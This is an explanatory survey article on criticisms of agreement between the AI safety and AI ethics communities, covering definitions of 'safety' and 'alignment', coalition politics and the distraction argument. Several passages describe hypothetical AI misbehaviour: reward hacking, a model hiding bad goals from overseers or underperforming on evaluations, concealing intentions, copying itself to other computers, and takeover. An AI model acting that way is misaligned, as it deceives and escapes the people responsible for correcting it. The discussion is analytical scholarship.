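# Critiques of cross-community agreement on AI risk

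## The communities involved and the four charges against their agreement

Convergence on AI risk means that members of different communities name the same risks from artificial intelligence (AI) as priorities, or back the same agenda for dealing with them. Such convergence was rare for most of the past decade. Researchers who studied discrimination by existing software and researchers who feared that future machines would escape human control worked separately, often with some contempt for each other. By 2026 people from both groups were signing the same documents, alongside trade unionists, pastors and politicians from both ends of American politics. Critics on several sides doubt that the signatories agree on much. Some call the agreement superficial because the signatories share a label or a sentence, but not a view of what it means or what anyone should do about it. Others call it strategic,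 meaning that people offer it to gain something, such as legitimacy, votes, money or attention.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the research and advocacy community that works mainly to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. Its members worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or damage to civilisation, and above all about existential risk, the subset that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a strong influence from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned these worries into an engineering agenda in *Concrete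 Problems in AI Safety*, which lists five problems: negative side effects; reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted; scalable oversight, or supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check; safe exploration; and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Much current work goes into interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures).

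AI ethics is the research and advocacy community that works on fairness, accountability, labour and rights. It usually focuses on present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and exploitation of workers. Silva and Oduro (2026) describe in *Whose Safety?* how the field grew out of empirical work on such systems, including face-analysis software whose error rates differed by race and gender and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. The field also draws on critical theory and on science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology.

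The two communities tend to diagnose the same failure differently. Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified women. Someone trained in AI safety will probably suspect that the developers gave the program the wrong objective, and look for a better one and a way to test it. Someone trained in AI ethics will ask whose past decisions supplied the data, who chose to automate the job, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, the safety community sees alignment (making AI act as people intend) as a problem of control, while the ethics community sees it as a problem of justice.

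They also publish in different places. AI ethics has two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both dating from 2018. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Its technical papers go to general machine-learning conferences, and much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, many of them from company laboratories. According to Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the community also develops and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes an intellectual ecosystem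 outside the university, free of academia's baggage and perhaps of some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, identifies heavy reliance on trust and personal reputation as one drawback.

The communities also differ over what counts as evidence. A technical safety paper usually rests on benchmark scores, deliberate attacks or measurements of a model's inner workings. For dangers that no existing system has caused, safety researchers lean on theoretical argument and forecasts. Researchers in AI ethics also use automated metrics, but they give more weight to audits, studies of the people affected and records of systems in use. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that result from this difference. Critics in AI ethics object that safety researchers put probabilities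 on catastrophes without evidence, while safety researchers say that AI ethics dismisses uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. Since nobody could study human extinction after it happened, it is hard to see a common standard that would satisfy both groups.

Dividing the field into two camps oversimplifies it. Bristow and colleagues call the division a caricature that people nonetheless act on, and point to disagreements inside each camp and views that fit neither. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for general readers, likewise describes many factions. The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" are worse. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that these labels combine four separate scales: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. For instance, whether today's algorithms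 will entrench inequality for generations is a question about current capabilities and distant effects. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) wanted to drop the labels altogether because many leading experts thought the supposedly long-term event might arrive within the decade.

Since about 2018, scholars have proposed ways for people focused on near-term and long-term AI to cooperate. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that "presentists" and "futurists" should stop arguing and unite as "societalists", who develop AI for its benefits to society, against "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Baum hoped both sides would gain from having more AI researchers who care about social effects, technical work that makes any AI system less harmful, and policy on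 current AI that builds the expertise governments will need later. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people who care about the distant future should attend to present research directions, policies and collaborations because these could shape long-term outcomes. They also argued that people working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that researchers who stated their assumptions openly would find new collaborators, quarrel less and notice neglected topics. Baum expected the best opportunities to require no compromise or sacrifice from anyone, and much of the later criticism in effect denies this.

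### The groups that joined later

Those proposals were addressed to researchers and the policy people around them. The coalition that formed in the 2020s is wider and much more political. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned against extreme technological risks since 2014, announced a declaration of 33 principles for AI. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), lists supporters including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It also lists the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the parents' group Parents RISE! and Progressive Democrats of America. The populist-right media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed the declaration, as did the veteran left-wing campaigner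 Ralph Nader. That September the institute put Bannon on the programme of a "Pro-Human Assembly" with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the programme also included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

These groups brought their own grievances, which are not obviously the same as worries about biased credit scores or machines that resist shutdown. The unions are concerned about work. Bloomberg's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) describes labour leaders and a handful of lawmakers meeting to plan a response to AI that displaces workers. The bereaved parents want protection from particular products. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted in Hardin's announcement, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist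 project to supplant the human person and our families".

The declaration's endorsers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who regard extinction from AI as a real possibility. They also include Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who in 2023, as Häggström recounts, dismissed that possibility as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can endorse the declaration without inconsistency, because its five themes (human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability) can appeal to them for other reasons. But readers cannot tell from the names alone how much these signatories agree about.

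### Superficial and strategic agreement

Critics often conflate the charge that the agreement is superficial, which concerns its content, with the charge that it is strategic, which concerns the motive behind it. Either can be true without the other. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, draw a related distinction between evaluating a particular risk and the politics of risk. Four invented cases show how the two judgements combine.

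A pastor and a computer scientist might both sincerely endorse the principle that humanity must remain in control of AI. The pastor means that no machine should take the place of a parent or a priest, while the scientist means that operators must always be able to switch the system off. Their agreement is shallow, because they would disagree as soon as they had to judge a companion chatbot that its operators could always switch off.

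An agreement can be both entirely strategic and deep. Suppose a union and a safety organisation are drafting a bill. The union wants advance notice of layoffs caused by automation, and the safety organisation wants companies to report dangerous incidents. Each supports the other's clause because it needs the other's votes. Before they go public, they settle every definition, deadline and penalty, and either of them could explain the whole bill to a judge.

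A company's agreement is strategic and shallow if it advertises a commitment to "responsible AI" because customers like the phrase, but has no idea what it would refuse to build. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar practice, co-optation, in which people invoke the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods, priorities or commitments. By contrast, a bias auditor and a safety researcher might have a sincere and deep agreement that outside inspectors should examine AI models before release. They agree on which records the inspectors should see and who may stop a release, and they would want all this even if nobody ever learned of their support.

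Knowing whether people agreed out of self-interest or in good faith does not show whether their agreement has content. The charges of self-interest and emptiness also call for different tests. An interviewer can find out what people mean by asking them to define a term, sort some examples or choose between two measures. Motive is harder to establish, because the people best placed to report it have reasons to flatter themselves. Their behavior once the agreement requires them to give something up is better evidence.

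### Four charges that could prove false

Almost any coalition contains some vagueness and some self-interest, so a critic who alleges only that much will almost always be right. Criticisms of the agreement on AI risk are worth testing when evidence could contradict them.

One charge is that people who endorse the same list of risks define the items on it in incompatible ways. "Safety" is an obvious candidate. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving the word for human extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it harms. The charge would gain support if signatories, questioned separately, classified the same incidents differently, or if they wanted measures that defeat one another. It would lose support if their definitions differed in wording but picked out the same incidents and remedies. It would also weaken, as a charge against agreement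 between communities, if definitions varied as much within each community as between them. Having different reasons for the same action is not enough to support the charge, because people can knowingly agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, call this an incompletely theorised agreement, a term borrowed from law.

Another charge is that coalitions mainly trade legitimacy. On this view, a safety organisation gains the standing of a mass movement when a union or church signs its statement, the union or church gains the authority of famous scientists, and the text matters less than who else signs it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a milder version, in which groups share conferences and forums, state their priorities side by side, avoid the hard questions and come away with "an appearance of unity". Every joint statement lends its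 signatories some credibility, so the charge depends on showing that this is the main thing the coalition does. Evidence for it would be signatories who had no earlier record on the issue and did no later work on it, or whose positions shifted when a grant or a wave of publicity arrived. Evidence against it would be members who had made the same demand before the coalition existed, or who kept spending money or political capital on it after the publicity ended, particularly where this annoyed their own supporters.

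Critics in both AI ethics and AI safety charge that joint agendas sacrifice their field's priorities. Those in AI ethics say such agendas subordinate present harms. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety, through political influence and money, has already moved political attention from harms that affect the public now to threats that its advocates call existential. Critics in AI safety say joint agendas dilute work on catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller report an engineering objection, which they call the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity may be too vague to guide changes to a model. A safety researcher who accepts this objection has reason to fear a shared programme full of such calls. Bristow and colleagues write that some safety researchers compare exclusive attention to algorithmic harms with rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

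Testing either form requires estimating what each side would probably have obtained alone. Suppose a joint bill loses its anti-discrimination clauses in negotiation, while its clauses on catastrophic risk keep their budget and penalties. That would support the complaint from AI ethics, provided the lost clauses had a chance of passing in a bill of their own. The reverse would support the complaint from AI safety. Both complaints could be right if each side got less by working together than it would have separately. Laws and research programmes that keep both sets of priorities, with funding and powers for each, would count against both complaints.

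The remaining charge is that competition for money and attention makes the alliance unstable. It builds on the distraction argument, the claim that attention or money for one class of AI risk comes at the expense of another. Häggström gives the clearest account of when this holds. If the total attention available to the two fields is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But news about AI safety might also increase the total by persuading people that the effects of AI in general deserve thought, and some of the new attention might go to AI ethics. Suppose that each extra unit of attention to AI safety raises the combined total by *s* units. Attention to AI ethics then changes by *s* − 1 units, so it falls by a full unit if the total is fixed (*s* = 0), stays the same if *s* = 1, and rises if *s* is greater than 1. The same calculation applies to money, and to the effect of AI ethics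 on AI safety, though *s* may differ in each case.

Even a low *s* would not establish the charge, because rivals for the same donors can remain allies as long as the joint campaign brings each more than it could win alone. Resentment does exist. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one expert said of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body set up to bring the two fields together, that "the safety groups have money and presence". Establishing the charge therefore requires showing both that gains for one field cause losses for the other and that partners quit or turn on each other when funding shifts. Evidence of spillover would weaken the first claim, and coalitions that lasted through years of unequal funding would weaken the second.

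## Whether shared risk terms hide incompatible definitions

People who endorse the same warning about AI may have different events in mind, which is where the charge that their agreement is superficial begins. Two groups can share a label for a risk but disagree about the mechanism, meaning how the harm would come about. Different mechanisms usually threaten different people, so the groups may also disagree about the victims. They may then want different evidence before anyone acts, since there are records of past harms but only arguments for future ones. Finally, they may favour remedies that have nothing in common or that undo each other. The earlier disagreements matter to a coalition mainly because they can lead to this last one, though groups that dispute the mechanism can still support the same remedy.

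Definitions of "safety" differ in scope. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. They concede that safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their goal more narrowly, in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes a technical definition, under which a safe system avoids causing unintended harm, and leaves deliberate attacks to the separate field of security. It notes that influential documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* use "safety" for the whole range of risks from advanced AI.

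Suppose a fraudster clones a young man's voice and uses it to trick his grandmother out of her savings. This is a safety failure under the broad definition, but it is far too small to count under the catastrophic one, and it probably falls outside the technical one because the software did what its user intended. The evidence for this harm is a police report, and a sensible remedy might be a delay on large bank transfers. Someone worried about catastrophe relies on forecasts and wants developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, which would have done little to protect the grandmother.

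People can disagree about the standard of proof even when they are discussing the same event. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that existential risks allow no second chance, so society cannot wait for a failure and then correct it. The investor Marc Andreessen objects that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses. If the only decisive test would be fatal, the two will not agree on when the evidence is good enough, however a statement about the risk is worded.

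### Competing priorities within "alignment"

Specialists have not settled on one meaning of "alignment", although it is a more technical word. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that it can mean agreement with a particular user or with the values of society at large. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that the different meanings compete. They ask anyone who uses the word what they are trying to align and with what, and they sort the answers into three ideals.

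Under the ideal of task reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in the society where people use it. Takeover avoidance concerns the goals of very capable future systems, and under it, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A video recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers asked, meets the ideal of task reliability but fails social judiciousness if it also makes people addicted or polarised.

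Jha and colleagues then distinguish between harms from misdirected competence, caused by AI systems that are highly competent at some set of tasks, and harms from incompetence, caused by systems that are incompetent at some set of tasks. An AI takeover would have to be a harm from misdirected competence, since an incompetent system could not carry one out. Policing software that learns shallow or biased associations from its data causes harms from incompetence. People who care about social judiciousness have to worry about both, because they also fear that manipulators will use highly persuasive chatbots.

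Reducing one kind of harm may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. The main example in the paper is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. A researcher concerned about misinformation wants less of it. But a model that is more accurate about facts may also understand its own situation better, including when someone is testing it. If such a model had bad goals, it could more easily hide them from its overseers or deliberately underperform in an evaluation. So a researcher who fears takeover may object to the improvement unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Conversely, a developer who kept a model ignorant to keep it harmless would leave its errors in place.

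A second tension is between getting a system to do what people want and stopping it from doing what they do not want. These demands are logically equivalent, since "whatever the system does, we want" means the same as "whatever we do not want, the system does not do". In practice, though, developers check the first against a fixed list of tasks, while the second covers everything the system might do. A system can therefore improve on the listed tasks while getting worse elsewhere. Jha and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, models from 2025 that hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5 on one test of factual accuracy. They also cite the worry that training a model to write inoffensive reasoning may teach it to conceal its intentions.

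This shows that an intervention can plausibly serve one ideal and damage another, but not how often that happens. Jha and colleagues leave to future research how far measures against hallucination increase the abilities a scheming model would need. They accept that filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models can serve several ideals together, but reply that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly complementary should give a positive argument for it. That is a fair demand, and it also applies to anyone who claims the ideals broadly conflict.

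Their strongest claim, that no single ideal could unify these ideals, seems to go too far. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once, but a model could be truthful, fair in its effects and free of any wish to take over. A drug that lowers blood pressure may strain the kidneys, and doctors do not conclude from this that there are two incompatible concepts of health. The hallucination example likewise describes a side effect, which countermeasures might remove.

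An ambiguous risk term can cause practical problems even when its meanings are compatible. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without specifying which ideal this means. An official who orders an alignment audit on that basis might receive a test for demographic bias when the worry was a model that copies itself to other computers, or the reverse. Such an audit would waste money and falsely reassure people about a risk it hadn't tested.

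### The precedent of AI ethics guidelines

AI policy has had a similar episode before. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published lists of principles for ethical AI that looked alike. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents up to April 2019, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies. The researchers coded the text by hand and sorted it under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

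| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where the documents diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose source code, use of data, limitations, investments or possible impact |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether the aim is unbiased data, diversity, a right to appeal or a share in AI's benefits |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether harm means discrimination, loss of privacy, bodily injury or something wider |
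| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, designers, institutions or the industry must answer for AI's decisions |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it through technical design, more research and awareness, or regulation |

The other six were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed in how they interpreted the principles, why they considered them important, which issues and actors they applied them to, and how they proposed to implement them. These differences sometimes followed the issuer's interests. For transparency, proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and nonprofits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from private companies. Some of the measures also conflicted. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but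 using them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

The counts probably overstate the convergence. "Justice and fairness" covers about twenty codes, including equality, accessibility, reversibility and redress, so a document promising only wider access to AI and another promising only a right to compensation would both count toward the 68. The researchers also read documents in only five European languages, and found none issued by an African or South American country. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which compares official Chinese and EU principles, objects to presuming consensus and holds that ethics is by nature not a matter of consensus.

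Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why lists of AI ethics principles are so similar. The more diverse the people who must agree, the more abstract their common text has to be. It therefore relies on what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, such as fairness and dignity, whose meaning depends on a person's wider political and moral beliefs. Reasonable people can interpret these concepts in conflicting ways, and the conflict becomes visible only when someone turns the principle into a requirement. Mittelstadt warns against confusing "high-level compromise" with consensus, and says that wide support for a principle does not justify the particular rules people later derive from it.

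Medicine is an apparent counterexample to this argument, because doctors also work from a few vague principles and disagree about what "health" means. Mittelstadt replies that medicine has four things AI development lacks: a common aim with legal duties to the patient, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and penalties for breaking the rules. Ethics committees, licensing boards and courts decide hard cases, and their decisions gradually establish what the principles require. This suggests that a vague term does limited harm when an institution has the authority to decide what it means.

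The precedent is only suggestive evidence about the present coalition. Jobin and colleagues compared organisations, not AI safety with AI ethics, and they found divergence within guidelines as well as between them. Some of the vagueness must therefore come from the genre, whichever communities are involved. Warnings about risk can also be more definite than lists of virtues, since people dispute the meaning of "extinction" much less than the meaning of "fairness". The same problem can still affect any ranking of named risks that does not define each item closely, including the one experts produced in a 2026 Delphi study.

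### A worked example: "power concentration"

"Power concentration" is one of the terms the new coalition relies on most, and it has at least two common readings. In the first, a few companies own the chips, data and models, and everyone else has to accept their terms. The victims are competitors, workers and customers, and the evidence is market shares and contracts. In the second, a small group gains control of an AI system powerful enough to let it overrule everyone else. The victims would be whole populations, and the evidence is capability tests and scenarios. Even the old guidelines disagreed about power. Jobin and colleagues found one document that recommended minimising its concentration as a way to make AI beneficial, and another that recommended using power for the benefit of human rights.

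A little notation makes the gap between label and remedy precise. The following case is an illustration, with invented parties. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of measures that party *i* accepts as a response to power concentration. Party 1 fears that a small group will seize a powerful system, and party 2 fears corporate monopoly:

*A*₁ = {licensing, weight security, compute reporting}

*A*₂ = {antitrust, open weights, compute reporting}

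Licensing means that a developer needs official permission to build or release the most capable models. Weight security means guarding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, against theft. Antitrust means restraining or breaking up dominant firms, and open weights means publishing the numbers for anyone to download. Compute reporting obliges developers to tell the government about very large training runs. The two sets share one measure:

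*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ = {compute reporting}

The two parties agree on only one of the five measures under discussion. Two of the others, publishing a model's weights and protecting them from theft, are incompatible. Yet both parties could sincerely sign the sentence "AI must not concentrate power", and their signatures would not show whether they support any of the same measures. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who also favour different remedies, are in a similar position.

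Adding a party can shrink the set of measures that everyone accepts but can never enlarge it. If a third party accepted only antitrust and open weights, the three would have no measure in common, even though the longer list of signatories would look more impressive.

This result needs two qualifications. First, a measure may be missing from a party's set because the party opposes it or because the party does not care about it. If party 2 is indifferent to licensing and party 1 is indifferent to antitrust, they can trade support and pass both. They cannot make the same trade over weight security and open weights for the same model. Second, the overlap can shrink when the measures are described in more detail. "Compute reporting" may split into two measures if party 1 wants confidential reports to a security agency and party 2 wants a public register.

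### When people can agree without agreeing on reasons

Defenders of alliance can answer with the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, which Stix and Maas borrow from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Bridging the gap*. They set two conditions for using such agreements in AI policy. The parties' underlying disagreement must be relatively intractable, so that they cannot expect to resolve it soon, and they must share an urgent practical problem. The precedents Stix and Maas cite include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people of very different beliefs supported.

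They suggest four areas where the method might work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military uses of AI, disinformation, and the protection of citizens from technological manipulation. In the last area, for example, one person might want to restrict opaque tools for shaping people's behaviour because companies already profit from surveillance, while another fears that a future regime could use such tools to make its own values permanent. Both can support the same restriction without agreeing on the reason for it.

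Stix and Maas also turn to the history of arms control. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists joined to oppose ballistic missile defences. They maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists, and their work helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

The limits they admit are serious. An agreement of this kind may be brittle because the parties never established where their agreement ends, and a new question can break it without warning. In the compute reporting example, if better methods allowed a small laboratory to train a dangerous model with far less computing power, Party 1 would want to lower the reporting threshold to include that laboratory. Party 2, which supported the rule in order to monitor the largest developers, might see the change as a new burden on those developers' competitors.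 Any proposed amendment would revive the disagreement over reasons that both sides had set aside.

Stix and Maas add that the method is a stopgap, and that agreeing on a policy too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. Their most important warning is against agreeing on vague principles. Agreeing that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", rather than on a policy such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, would be a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since the parties would suppress their disagreement and get no action in return. They also hope for shared norms of "improved precaution" in publishing research, but this suggestion is weak by the same standard, because parties 1 and 2 dispute whether precaution allows the release of model weights.

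The reply succeeds where the parties' sets of measures overlap and they have written down the common measure in enough detail to apply it, but not where they share only the name of the risk. Under Sunstein's idea, people can leave their reasons unstated, but they still have to say what they are agreeing to do.

### Terms that work because they are flexible

A bolder defence is that a term can be useful because different groups read it differently. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) developed this idea from the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories of evolution and ecology. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of Californian nature. Amateur collectors liked camping and collecting, trappers wanted payment, and the university wanted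 prestige and local standing. Many shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the rest took part for money. Together they built an important collection, even though the collectors were satisfied with preserving the animals and Grinnell saw that as only the start of a scientific argument.

Star and Griesemer explained this partly by boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and robust enough to keep a common identity wherever people use them. One was the map of California. Collectors filled in the state's outline with trails and campsites, and biologists filled in the same outline with ecological zones. Others were the specimens, the idea of a species, and the standard forms on which collectors recorded each animal.

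*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes similar objects in AI regulation, such as an AI system that engineers build, lawyers assess and managers run. A single requirement can likewise serve as a specification, a legal obligation or a benchmark. The three groups do not need to share a definition of the system as long as they are all dealing with the same system.

It is less clear that a phrase such as "power concentration" qualifies as a boundary object. Besides flexible concepts, the museum had Grinnell's strict methods for labelling, preserving and describing specimens, which Star and Griesemer considered equally important to its success. These methods specified how people should work but not why, whereas a declaration of principles often gives a reason for concern without specifying the work. The museum's partners could also mostly pursue their own purposes without interfering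 with each other's. An amateur's enjoyment of a camping trip, for example, did not damage the zoologist's data. Where interests did clash, as when a farmer would rather sell an animal than keep it intact, the museum could offer money. No such arrangement can satisfy both people who want a model's weights to be open and people who want them kept secret.

*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) recalls Star's later worry that people were applying the idea of a boundary object to any object that left some room for interpretation. Shared terms can also fail when the parties do not know that they read them differently. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which concerns psychological words in the governance of AI agents, calls such a term a counterfeit boundary object. People can cooperate around a genuine boundary object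 while knowing that their readings differ, but with a counterfeit, each side believes the other shares its reading, so nobody thinks to negotiate.

One way to test a term in a joint statement is to ask each signatory what the others mean by it. Flexibility in the term "human control" helps a safety researcher and a union official if each can describe what the other means and point to a form, an inspection or a record that serves both purposes. If each would be surprised by the other's answer, they have a misunderstanding that has not yet caused a problem.

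### Accumulative risk as a common definition

The remaining option is to write a single definition that both communities can accept. Kasirzadeh (2024) attempts this for existential risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine pursuing a goal at humanity's expense. In the alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

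A scenario set in 2040 shows how this might work. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights have each done damage for years. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms alone would have ended civilisation. If the hypothesis is right, someone who works on disinformation or surveillance is also working on existential risk, and there is little reason to keep the two communities separate.

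Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread but poor evidence that they become irreversible, since most of the disrupted systems recovered. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which matters for a common definition because the thresholds would determine which present harms count. Two people could accept the hypothesis and still disagree about whether a biased hiring program brings collapse closer.

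The two kinds of risk also call for different remedies. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, the recommendation is a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. The proposed framework has a tier for each, so in the notation above it combines the two sets of measures instead of keeping only their overlap. That can work if the measures are compatible and there is money for both, but a central authority over advanced AI could itself become the concentrated power that party 2 fears.

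Some safety researchers have been receptive to the idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an account of existential risk from incremental AI development, discusses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work. The definition will appeal less to people in AI ethics who think discrimination is wrong whether or not it contributes to a collapse, and Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. It also offers little to a safety researcher who expects a sudden takeover and considers everything else secondary. It suits people who already believe present harms are weakening the institutions everyone's future depends on.

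Even the new term "accumulative AI risk" is now used in two senses. Kasirzadeh introduced it as a name for one kind of existential risk. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses it for risk that develops through repeated interactions between people and AI systems, and argues that this risk deserves sustained attention, just as existential risk does.

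## The opposite complaints that joint agendas neglect present harms or catastrophic risk

Even after partners agree on what their terms mean, they have to decide how to divide their time, money and political capital. Critics in AI ethics expect present harms to be neglected, while critics in AI safety expect the same of catastrophic risk. The two sides tend to have different coalitions in mind, and they describe the neglect differently.

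### Complaints from AI ethics

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. They asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The philosophy site Daily Nous reprinted the text in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

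The "AI pause" letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, and within days four of the paper's authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused the signatories of ignoring three existing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face digital border controls and workers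 traumatised by filtering AI output.

They allege that concern about imaginary "powerful digital minds" displaces the concern that real harms need. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, put it more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Their claim that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms is too strong by their own account. They endorse its call for watermarking, which is a measure against synthetic media, and its line that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is a complaint about concentrated power. The letter's clearest omission is the workers whose labour and data go into the models.

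Gebru and colleagues also think that talk of digital minds leads people to trust chatbots too readily and to hold software responsible for what its makers did. This would matter even if the letter had increased public interest in every kind of AI harm, because more people would blame the software instead of its makers. However, the signatories addressed their demand to the laboratories, and asking a company to stop building something usually implies that the company is responsible for it.

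The distraction argument generalises the complaint and rests on three premises: that attention and money for AI risks are limited, that catastrophic risk takes some of both from present harms, and that the loss is not worth it. In a recent version, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) alleges three effects: policymakers waste effort on rules for systems that do not exist; dominant firms escape antitrust and privacy law by posing as the only credible guardians of safety; and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse.

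El Louadi mainly defends the third premise, arguing that by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI or the other steps that supposedly lead to superintelligence. This argument is weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. El Louadi offers much less support for the second premise, which only experiments and media data can settle.

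Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, question whether the safety community is a fit partner. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter most morally). They argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task, is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that discriminatory attitudes persist among the people building AGI, and that the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them evade accountability. On this account, the industry's defenders co-opt the words that its critics need.

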